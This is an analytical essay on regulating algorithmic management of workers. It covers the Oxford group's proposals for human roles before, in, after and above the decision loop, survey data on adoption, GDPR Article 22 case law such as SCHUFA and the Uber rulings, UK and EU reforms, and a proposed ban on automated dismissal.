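# Restoring human agency over algorithmic management: rules before, in, after and above the loop

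## Algorithmic management and the loss of human control over workplace decisions

Algorithmic management is the use of software to monitor or evaluate workers, or to support or make decisions about their work, pay, discipline or dismissal. It originated in the gig economy, where platforms such as Uber use software to match customers with drivers and to set prices and routes. During the Covid-19 pandemic it spread quickly to conventional employers, partly because vendors built it into office and business programs that firms already had. Retailers, warehouses and healthcare providers now use it.

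Lawmakers have mostly responded by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone. A group of labour lawyers at Oxford has proposed a narrower ban, covering only automated dismissal, along with other measures. Workers would have a say before an employer introduces a system, a person would explain and review any decision a worker disputes, and the employer would study the system's effects on the whole workforce every year. How much these measures could achieve depends on what control people have lost to the software and who has lost it.

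### What the term covers

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law, leads the Oxford group. Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic management*, give a definition in two parts:

- gathering or generating information, even anonymous information, in order to organise, supervise or judge people's work;
- using such information to help with, or wholly automate, any decision on working conditions: whether someone gets work, what they earn, their hours, safety, promotion and contract, and whether the employer disciplines or dismisses them.

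Meeting either part of the definition is enough. It covers an employer who records how fast people type but never acts on it, and one whose managers see a score on screen but make every decision themselves. The software does not have to be artificial intelligence, since ordinary programs that follow fixed rules also count. The definition also includes anonymous information, which can still affect individual workers. Whole Foods, an American grocery chain, used software to give hundreds of its stores a "risk score" for union activity. A store's score does not identify any worker, but closing the store because of it would put everyone there out of a job.

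Shift scheduling is a more ordinary case. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that schedules shifts using past sales for each hour of the week, expected deliveries, employees' availability, attendance records and perhaps the speed at which each cashier scans goods. The program produces a rota that determines who works on Saturday and whether someone gets thirty hours next week or twelve. Because the chain pays by the hour, the rota also determines what people earn. If the program gives slow scanners fewer hours, it evaluates their performance and penalizes them in the same step, even if nobody at the chain thinks of it that way. The store manager may change the rota, approve it or never look at it.

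Adams-Prassl and colleagues write that these "just-in-time" schedules often make work more intense and hours unpredictable. Employers can do better, and Adams-Prassl's June 2026 policy brief, *Regulating AI at Work*, gives an example. The British telecommunications company BT worked with its mobile engineers to design a program that assigns them repair jobs. The program matched jobs to people more accurately and saved money, while the engineers kept a say in their schedules and could still react to surprises in the field.

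### Who loses control

The Oxford group's account begins with managers. Most firms buy the software from outside, and a store manager who did not choose the scheduling program, and cannot see or change how it weighs sales against attendance, can do little except pass on the result. Adams-Prassl and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, managers have no control over dismissals in their own office or plant. The firm also suffers, because managers who do not know what a program can do, or how it fails, make poorer decisions. The loss of managers' discretion is harder to measure. A manager can make an exception for a cashier whose child is ill, whereas a scheduling program can do so only if somebody foresaw the case.

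Workers had less control than managers to begin with. They mainly lose the chance to influence a decision by talking to the person who makes it, since that person may now only pass it on. They also know little about which data the employer collects or how the data affect them. Knowing more does not always help. For example, a cashier who learns that their hours depend on scanning speed has a reason to scan faster, even when good judgement or a safety rule calls for slowing down.

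Workers' representatives, such as union officials and members of works councils (bodies that employees elect to deal with management), lack information about these systems. Many faults in a system show up only in data on many workers. A cashier who gets few Saturday shifts may think it is bad luck. Only someone who can see all the cashiers' hours would notice that, for example, people who have returned from parental leave get fewer of these shifts. Information can also come too late. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that representatives who hear of a system shortly before its installation have no real influence over it. By then the employer has chosen what the system will measure.

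The Oxford group's aim of "restoring human agency" therefore means different things for different people. Giving the store manager more power does not in itself help the cashier, who may well prefer a consistent program to a manager with favourites. If the works council gains a right to give its views, the store manager still depends on the vendor as much as before.

### Responsibility between employer and vendor

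Employment law holds employers liable for how they hire, direct, discipline and dismiss workers. This gives employers a reason to behave well and gives wronged workers a remedy. The law assumes that someone at the firm exercised these powers, but it becomes hard to say who did when the firm uses bought software. In the supermarket, the vendor wrote the program and chose its default weights, a team at head office adjusted the settings, and the store manager published the rota. When a cashier loses half her hours because of a wrong attendance record, each of them can blame another.

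Adams-Prassl gives the example of employers who pay outside companies to check job applicants by automated searches of criminal-record databases. The reports frequently contain errors, such as a match with the wrong person, and hardly anyone checks them by hand before the employer reads them. The applicant loses the job because of a mistake that the employer did not make and perhaps could not see.

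Adams-Prassl (2025) points out in *Should we ban automated decisions?* that existing rules, such as those against discrimination, still apply when a machine takes the decision. The difficulty is in enforcing them, because a worker has to find out where the fault lay and then prove it, and the evidence may be held by a vendor with whom the worker has no contract. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to keep employers responsible for software they buy in, and to hold vendors accountable for flawed products as well. Workers would then not have to work out whom to bring a claim against, though the employer would still need the vendor's help to explain what went wrong.

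### Four places for a person

Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when an automated process cannot take effect until a person acts. The Oxford group extends the metaphor to other stages of a system's life and makes a proposal for each.

Humans *before* the loop are workers or their representatives who take part in decisions on the design, purchase, configuration and introduction of a system. At the supermarket, they would discuss whether scanning speed should affect the rota at all, and how many days' notice staff should get. The group proposes a right to information and consultation, under which the employer must tell representatives of a planned change and hear their views but may then go ahead. Where national law already gives representatives a stronger right, such as co-determination (a right to block a measure until they agree or an arbitration body decides), the group would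 extend it to algorithmic management. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that consultation can still change something when a vendor has already finished the product, because firms rarely use such products without customising them first.

The human *in* the loop must make or approve an individual decision before it takes effect. The group asks for this only for dismissals, where the person's involvement must be "meaningful", meaning that they have the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Shifts, bonuses and warnings could remain automatic. The group keeps the requirement narrow because a manager who had to approve every shift would soon approve them all without reading them.

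A human *after* the loop steps in once the affected worker challenges a decision. The cashier with twelve hours could ask for the reasons in writing, discuss them with someone competent, get a review and have the rota corrected if the facts or the method behind it were wrong. These rights would apply to decisions that software only supports as well as those it makes.

Humans *above* the loop examine the effects of a year of rotas rather than a single rota. They check, for instance, whether earnings have become less stable or accidents more frequent late in long shifts. Under the corresponding proposal, the employer would draw up an annual impact assessment, a documented study of a system's effects and the safeguards against harm, in consultation with representatives and publish it with confidential details removed.

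These four proposals are the second half of a list of eight, in which they carry the numbers seven, five, six and eight. The first half concerns privacy and information:

1. Employers may not monitor workers in certain places, such as bathrooms or outside work, or for certain purposes, such as predicting who will join a union.
2. They may use algorithmic management only on a few legal grounds, which do not include the worker's consent, and only in a proportionate way.
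3. They must tell each worker and applicant which systems they use and how those systems work.
4. They must give representatives the same information and, where the individuals agree, access to the data on them.

The 2026 brief repeats the list almost word for word, but shifts the emphasis of the right to human review by presenting it as a right to accurate decisions based on a valid process. Adams-Prassl had meanwhile become more doubtful about general bans. The 2023 blueprint presents the other human roles as additions to a limited ban. The 2025 discussion paper instead raises the question of whether a general right to a human decision should exist, and treats targeted bans and the roles around the loop as a possible replacement for it.

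### How common the practice is

Estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. For the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, each from a different firm, in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. They asked about 15 uses of software. Four serve to instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules or tasks. Seven monitor them, with objects that range from working time to the tone of phone calls. The remaining four evaluate them: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. The OECD published the following adoption rates in its policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

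| Firms with at least one tool | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| of any kind | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| to instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| to monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| to evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

A firm counts in the top row if it uses even one tool, including something as simple as a program that records working time. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. The bottom row is more relevant to human control because evaluation is closest to decisions on pay and discipline. The European figure in that row falls to about a third. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms had software to sanction poor performance and 23 per cent had software to reward good performance. American firms also stood out for how intensively they used these tools, with more than three quarters of managers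 there reporting ten or more of the 15 uses.

The managers' opinions only partly support the claim that software takes control away from them. Sixty per cent said that the tools improved their decisions, and one reason they gave was greater autonomy. Yet nearly two thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent could not follow the software's logic, and the same share saw too little protection for workers' health. These findings are compatible, because a manager may decide faster and with more information but still be unable to explain the software's recommendation or say who is accountable for it.

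In October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a short opinion survey, on small, medium-sized and somewhat larger ("mid-cap") companies in the EU. The news site EUbusiness reported in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) that 42 per cent used artificial intelligence of any sort or algorithmic management. This figure includes firms whose only such tool is a chatbot for customers. Customer service was the most common use, at 47 per cent, ahead of performance monitoring at 36 per cent and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent. These are shares of the companies that use the tools, as The Brussels Times explained in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). On that reading, roughly 15 per cent of all surveyed companies monitor performance with such software, and about 13 per cent use it for logistics,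 planning or scheduling.

Ninety per cent of the companies also said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. If that is right, a ban on fully automated decisions would change little in these firms, and much depends on whether the people who decide do more than confirm what the software recommends. A questionnaire answered by employers cannot establish that. Forty-nine per cent of the companies said they did not trust such systems in staff matters, which may make some of their managers more careful.

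Surveys of managers have other limitations. They count firms, so a company with one tool in one department weighs as much as a company that schedules and scores its whole staff by computer. They record what managers believe about workers' health but don't measure how workers feel. They also rely on employers' own reports of consultation. Almost two thirds of firms in the OECD survey reported consulting workers or their representatives. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, states in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that those consultations were mainly with managers.

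Workers give lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) draws on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which consisted of face-to-face interviews with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries. Among employees in the EU, 19 per cent said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their working hours. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 70,316 people in the 27 member states, which the Commission's research centre ran in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 24 per cent of workers have their working time allocated automatically. That is more than twice Eurofound's figure for working hours, although the two surveys took place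 at almost the same time and seem to measure the same thing, so none of these percentages can be trusted much as an exact measure. Workers can also report only the software they know about.

Employees are better placed to report the effects of algorithmic management. Eurofound defines job strain as job demands that exceed the resources, such as autonomy and support, that a worker has for meeting them. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more job strain. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation. Employees who experienced both monitoring and job strain reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement than either factor alone would predict, although the extra effect was small. Automated scheduling seemed to reduce the harm slightly in jobs that were already strained, but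 this result was only marginally significant. Using the telephone survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, especially where software directs how and how fast they work.

These are all associations measured at one point in time. Employers may introduce monitoring in jobs that were already hectic, in which case the software does not cause all the strain associated with it. But the results cast doubt on the idea that harm comes mainly from a few grave decisions. Pace, hours and constant measurement affect people every day, and having a person approve dismissals does not address them.

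### Three European laws

Three EU laws already regulate parts of algorithmic management. One of them, the Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831, gives people who work through digital labour platforms safeguards on data use, human oversight, consultation and the review of automated decisions. It does not cover conventional employment, a gap that the planned Quality Jobs Act would narrow.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies many AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires oversight and transparency for them. Because it is a product safety law, it gives workers few rights. It also does not cover scheduling programs too simple to meet its definition of AI.

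The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data in both platform work and conventional employment. It restricts fully automated decisions, but exceptions and unclear terms weaken that restriction. Aloisi and De Stefano observe that an employer can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair shifts.

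## The general ban on fully automated decisions and its weaknesses

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The same rule applies to a bank refusing a loan and an employer rejecting an applicant. Lawyers disagree about nearly every term in the article. The United Kingdom has replaced it, and EU lawmakers are working on an amendment.

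The ban originated in a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a judgment on a profile alone. Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to adopt a similar rule for automated evaluations of matters such as performance at work, creditworthiness and reliability. According to Adams-Prassl, EU lawmakers wanted to protect people's ability to influence decisions about themselves, and to stop decision-makers from abdicating responsibility to a machine. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept the rule but extended it to automated decisions that don't evaluate someone's personal traits, and added consent as an exception.

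### The conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold together:

- Someone is subject to a decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that does not bind anyone by itself, adds that a "measure" can count.
- The decision rests "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work or reliability.
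- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones. The recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

Even then, an organisation may leave the decision to software if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The recital also mentions an explanation, but the article does not, and lawyers still disagree about whether people have a right to one. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or union membership, face tighter limits.

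These safeguards apply only to people who have received a fully automated decision under one of the exceptions. If a manager had some real influence on the outcome, Article 22 does not apply, and the worker cannot use it to demand a review. An employer who adds a person to the process may therefore leave workers with fewer rights than an employer who openly relies on the contract exception.

Recruitment is a good test of the wording. Suppose the supermarket chain advertises a trainee manager post and gets 600 applications. Software scores them all, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and invites ten applicants to interview. One applicant ranks 340th. Nobody opens her application, and a week later she gets a standard rejection.

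### Token involvement and the Amsterdam rulings

The chain might reply that a recruiter ran the whole process. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this argument in 2018 guidance, which Adams-Prassl reprints in part. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It does not count as human involvement if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect the organisation to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

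On this test the 340th applicant has an easy case, because nobody looked at her application. Her case would be just as easy if the recruiter had selected all 550 remaining names and clicked "reject". It would be harder if the recruiter had skimmed each low-scoring application for a few seconds and moved two others forward, because a person would then have changed some outcomes, though not hers. Changing only two outcomes out of 550 could mean that the recruiter was inattentive or that the software was good. A court cannot tell which from the numbers alone, so it has to look at what the recruiter knew and was free to do.

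In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review at Uber was meaningful. Uber's systems had flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened. The court agreed about three of them, Turki reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, a Swedish union lawyer, says in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) that the court found Uber's human review merely symbolic.

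Much depended on the burden of proof. The court required Uber to show that its review team had not rubber-stamped the alerts, and did not ask for proof from the drivers, who could not have known what happened inside the team.

In parallel cases, six Uber drivers and a group of drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked for their data and for information on how the software affected their work. The Uber drivers asked about matching, prices and ratings, among other things. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The definition of a fully automated decision matters here too, because the GDPR's right of access requires an organisation to explain the logic of such decisions in particular. A company that successfully argues that a human made a decision may not have to reveal much about the software behind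 it.

The incentive to keep a person in the process for show remains. Ben Wagner, who studied border searches, self-driving cars and social media moderation, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp decisions. Wagner objects that rules for purely automated decisions do not cover these systems. Under the official guidance and the Amsterdam court's interpretation, Article 22 does cover them, but somebody first has to suspect that the human was a formality and then go to court over it.

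### Decisions made in several stages

Hiring, like most workplace procedures, alternates between steps done by software and steps done by people. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale worked out how this affects Article 22. Their main difficulty was identifying where in the process the decision is made.

If the decision is the choice of whom to hire, a recruiter made it after reading 50 applications, and Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is the exclusion of each unsuccessful applicant, the 550 people whose applications the recruiter never read have received a fully automated decision. Binns and Veale also note that a process with plenty of human input overall may still be fully automated for some of the people in it. The second reading fits the text better, because Article 22 protects the individual who is subject to a decision, and no one reviewed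 the applications of these 550 individuals.

An early automated step can also rule out outcomes that a later human step appears to leave open. The recruiter may be free to hire any of the 50, but has no chance to hire the person ranked 340th.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a two-stage process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise Article 22 would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, even though the bank that formally made the decision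 lacked the information to do so.

The case concerned a loan, but employers also establish and terminate contracts. OnLabor's article applies the ruling to an employer who uses software to rank staff for promotion and then does little more than approve the ranking. The employer may have no right to do this, even though a person signs off on every promotion. The ruling also casts doubt on the low figures employers report for fully automated decisions, because these probably leave out cases in which a manager nearly always follows a score.

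For the rejected applicant, the ruling helps most if an outside company scored the applications and the chain followed the scores, because the scoring then counts as the decision. The scoring company could hardly rely on the contract exception, which covers only a contract between the person and the organisation that decides. If the chain ran the software itself, there was no third party, and the ruling does not literally apply. But it would be strange if an employer could escape Article 22 by doing the scoring in-house.

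The court did not specify what counts as "strongly". A cut-off that nobody ever overrides must qualify. The case of the applicant in 45th place is less certain, because the recruiter did read her application, but with a mediocre score at the top of the page. Biber (2024) argues in *Between Humans and Machines* that recent European judgments have made the law on automated decisions more precise, whereas Adams-Prassl believes that *SCHUFA* has added to the confusion. The ruling did settle that a human signature at the end is not enough to avoid Article 22. But it did so by making "solely" a matter of degree, and employers now have to guess how much human involvement is enough.

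### Significant effects

Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. A job rejection has none in that sense, since the applicant had no contract to lose, so the ban covers it only if its effect is "similarly significant". The recital's reference to e-recruiting strongly suggests that it is. But the chain could argue that the applicant probably lost very little, since 40 of the 50 people whose applications the recruiter read did not get an interview either, and only one person got the job. The answer depends on whether the loss is judged by the job, which she was unlikely to get, or by the chance to compete for it, which the software removed.

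Binns and Veale point out that a system may have serious effects for some people and trivial ones for others, and that it is unclear whether "significant" refers to the effects a system could have on a person or the effects it did have. An employer choosing software needs to know this in advance, while a worker who complains can only point to what happened.

Everyday management fits the wording of Article 22 least well, because the article refers to "a decision", in the singular. Losing one Saturday shift is a small matter, but a hundred small allocations over a year may cost a cashier a quarter of her income. Regulators have sometimes taken the broader view. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each over systems that scored riders and allocated work. According to OnLabor's article, the fines were for too little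 transparency and too few opportunities to challenge the results. But the allocation of work is nearly all there is to a delivery rider's relationship with the company. An employee on a fixed salary who is given unpleasant tasks by a program would have a weaker case.

### The contract exception at work

For employers, consent is the least useful of the three exceptions, because it must be freely given to be valid and a person who needs the job can hardly refuse. Each country decides whether to pass laws authorising automated decisions in employment. The remaining exception is for contracts, and almost everything an employer does has some connection with a contract of employment.

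For the exception to apply, the automated decision must be "necessary" for entering into a contract. In their guidance, the data protection authorities accept that an automatic first sift may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot in practice find suitable candidates without one. The supermarket's argument is much weaker because it had only 600 applications. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 50 hours, which is tedious but possible. If the exception did apply, the applicant could ask for a person to look at her case and could contest the result. But she would have to know that software had rejected her, and a standard email may not make that clear.

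Rules meant to protect workers can widen the contract exception in Article 22. The European Commission's first draft of the Platform Work Directive allowed platforms to process workers' data only where this was strictly necessary for the contract. Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth pointed out on the Oxford Law Blogs that any system which passed this test would therefore also qualify for the exception, so the platform could fully automate its decisions. They proposed closing the gap with a specific rule that a person must always be involved in terminations.

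### A prohibition or a right to object

The phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to" can mean either that an employer may not take a fully automated decision unless an exception applies, or that the employer may do so until the person objects. The 340th applicant does not know how the chain sorted the applications, so under the second reading she would lose her protection because she would not know to object.

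The data protection authorities chose the first reading in their guidance. In *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which the person does not have to invoke. That should have ended the dispute, but Adams-Prassl still presented it as open in 2025. The applicant gains little in practice. The chain has broken the law whether or not she objects, but it will face no consequences unless she complains or an authority investigates on its own initiative.

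### The argument for more specific rules

Adams-Prassl concludes from these difficulties that the law should not contain a general ban. Whether a person ought to decide depends on the field. A single provision for consumer finance, healthcare, public services and employment will be either too abstract to produce consistent results or too detailed to make sense in every field. National authorities and courts have contradicted one another even about when a decision is "based solely" on automated processing.

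Adams-Prassl also argues that lawmakers misunderstood the engineering idea they borrowed, because they assumed that a human in the loop makes a decision better. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm does something badly and add a person to make up for it. The person may not be able to do so in that position, and the combination can have faults that neither has alone. Adams-Prassl infers that human intervention can sometimes make matters worse.

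Targeted bans and the other human roles around the loop would replace the general ban. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, an abstract of September 2026, Adams-Prassl judges the existing right even more harshly, reviewing the reasons for having it, from accuracy to dignity, and concluding that it "has failed on all counts". Lobel (2024) makes a similar but broader complaint in *Automation Rights*, arguing that laws on AI concentrate on bans and neglect other tools, including technical standards, public investment and assessment.

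Specific rules might well do more for the rejected applicant than Article 22 does. Suppose the software marks people down for gaps in their employment history, and she spent three years caring for a parent. A recruiter forced to read all 600 applications might also hold the gap against her, or might be tired by the 340th. An annual check of who ends up below the cut-off could reveal the pattern, and a review on request could correct her result. Workers' representatives might have objected to the criterion before the chain used it.

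A ban on automated dismissal, however, would not protect her, because she was never hired. She would be protected only if lawmakers had also written a rule for recruitment.

### The argument for keeping the ban

The best-known defence of a general ban appeals to dignity. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and gives orders without listening or explaining. The other treats free citizens, talks with them about their illness and prescribes nothing until they are persuaded. The conversation is valuable to the free citizen even if both doctors prescribe the same medicine. By analogy, people whose livelihood is at stake should be able to deal with someone who can listen to them. This argument does not rest on accuracy, so experiments showing that people make more mistakes than software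 would not refute it.

It is a good argument for a hearing, but Article 22 does not generally provide one. The recruiter who spends twenty seconds on the 45th application complies with it, and the applicant never speaks to anyone. People have a right to give their point of view only under the exceptions, where software has already decided. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in *Strange Loops*, distinguish actual human involvement from the appearance of it. A ban that employers can satisfy with little effort encourages them to provide only the appearance. Someone who gets a letter signed by a manager who never considered the case is arguably worse off than someone who knows that a program decided, because the letter misleads them about whom or what to challenge.

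Another defence of the ban is accountability, since if a person must decide, there is someone to question afterwards. This had some force in the Uber case, because the company had to account for its reviewers' information and authority. But employers choose the reviewers and can choose someone junior. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that reviewers have to take responsibility for decisions while the executives and engineers who designed the process keep the power. Employers are liable whether or not a person decides, so the ban mainly adds someone who can be questioned about the decision, rather than another responsible party.

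Accuracy is another reason to require human review. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), a case about state surveillance of traffic and location data, the Court of Justice reasoned that automated analysis always involves some margin of error. It therefore required a human to re-examine each result individually before the state takes any measure against a person. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud alert about a driver. But review works only if the reviewer can find the errors, which Adams-Prassl doubts. Errors are probably easier to find in a fraud alert that a driver can rebut with a receipt than in a score made up of two hundred variables.

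The ban's default is easier to defend. Under Article 22, an employer who wants to leave a decision to software must find an exception and justify it, whereas a list of specific bans would let the employer automate anything not listed. Lawmakers are also slow to write such lists. Conventional employment still has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, so Article 22 is one of the few rules the rejected applicant can use today. Specific rules would also have vague terms, since even a ban on automated dismissal needs a test for when human involvement is meaningful.

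Adams-Prassl is probably right that the general ban has delivered little of what its drafters wanted. But the proposal is to replace the ban with specific rules, and a legislature may repeal the ban without passing those rules. That is a reason to pass the rules first.

### Reform in the United Kingdom and the EU

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU but has since dropped most of the general ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data. Organisations must inform people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human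 intervention and contest the result.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the official guidance into law. Under the Act, a British supermarket could use software to reject the 340th applicant without showing that this was necessary, but it would have to tell her about the decision and offer her a review. On paper, this is more than she would get in the EU if a court treated the recruiter's final choice as the decision. But the review comes after the rejection, perhaps after the job has been filled, and the Act has no special rules for employment to make up for the lost ban.

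The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its version of Article 22 was worded as a permission, allowing organisations to base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only in the three existing cases. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by" software alone.

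Member states resisted removing the prohibition more than they resisted easing the contract test. An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that restores the prohibition and the wording of a right, but the accompanying recital eases the contract test. Under the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an employer may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the employer should choose the least intrusive, but the recital does not require a comparison with human decision-making.

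Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, tested the Commission's proposal on past cases, including Uber's. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. It could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if its staff could have done the job. The argument could still have failed, because Uber would have had to show necessity in some sense. The drivers would also have kept their right to human intervention.

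EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and notes that any part of the text can still change before the two sides agree. If the final law keeps the easier contract test, the supermarket will no longer have to explain why nobody could spend 50 hours reading applications.

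## Requiring a human decision for dismissal

The Oxford group would replace the general ban with a rule that employers could not end someone's employment without "meaningful human involvement". Employers could still automate shifts, bonuses and warnings. EU law already contains a broader version of this rule for platform work, and a draft EU law would ban automated dismissal in all employment. California passed a similar law in 2026, which also covers discipline. The laws differ most in what the person must do. The EU's platform rules require a human to make the decision, while California's law allows a human to check the software's result instead.

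### Why only dismissal

Adams-Prassl and colleagues single out dismissal partly because it does unique and perhaps irreversible harm. They quote the labour lawyer Hugh Collins, who called it the tail that "wags the whole dog of the employment relation". Workers follow an employer's other instructions largely because the employer can dismiss them. A warehouse worker who thinks a target is unsafe will still try to meet it if she would lose her job for missing it. If she knows someone will listen to her before that happens, she can sometimes risk slowing down. A check on dismissal may therefore also protect workers who are never dismissed, if they trust it.

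Dismissal also happens at an identifiable moment, whereas hiring often alternates between automated and human steps without a clear point of decision. Notice and final pay already depend in law on when a job ended, and the British Employment Rights Act 1996 defines that date for such purposes. A disciplinary procedure may have several stages, but it normally ends with a final decision that a person can be made responsible for.

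A dismissal can be effectively decided before the day the worker loses her job. Suppose an employer dismisses people after three warnings and lets software issue the warnings. When a manager considers the case, the file contains three findings against the worker that nobody has checked. The manager's involvement is meaningful only if they are allowed to reopen those findings.

Another reason for limiting the rule to dismissal is that managers with too many decisions to approve would rubber-stamp them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, adds to that risk. This limit helps in an office of 40 people, which may dismiss one person a year. It helps less in a warehouse with 2,000 workers and high turnover, where a manager might handle several dismissals a week, all for low productivity.

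Naming dismissal explicitly also means lawmakers don't have to argue over which effects are "significant". The group would prohibit automated dismissal whatever legal ground the employer has for using the data, so an employer could not use the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR to avoid the ban.

### The Amazon warehouse in Baltimore

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a worker the company had dismissed from a Baltimore warehouse. The Verge published the letter in April 2019, and SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes the central passage. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". An Amazon spokesperson replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system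 terminated employees, and the company told The Verge that supervisors could override the process.

The letter and the reply are compatible because software can start a dismissal that goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor is allowed to step in but doesn't have to, so if they are busy that day, the worker loses her job. A human is in the loop only under the opposite default, where no dismissal happens until a person acts.

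Both statements came from an interested party. An employer has a reason to present a dismissal as automatic when answering to the Board, because a supervisor who took no part in it cannot have singled anyone out, and to stress human control when answering a journalist. Data on how often supervisors in Baltimore used the override would be more informative than either statement.

Suppose a picker in a similar warehouse, who collects goods for customers' orders, has a target of 100 items an hour. She has averaged 82 for two weeks because a conveyor near her station keeps breaking down. The software ranks her among the slowest workers and drafts a dismissal letter. A manager sees her name, her score and a button marked "confirm".

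Under the Oxford proposal, pressing the button is not enough if the manager has no time to look into the case or cannot find out about the conveyor. If the manager talks to the picker, checks the maintenance records and is free to cancel the letter, the employer has met the requirement, even if the manager then dismisses her. The proposal does not guarantee that the human decision is a good one, so she would still need ordinary dismissal law to challenge the reason.

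### A human decision under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted several of the Oxford group's ideas in its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a person's contract or account, as well as "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract.

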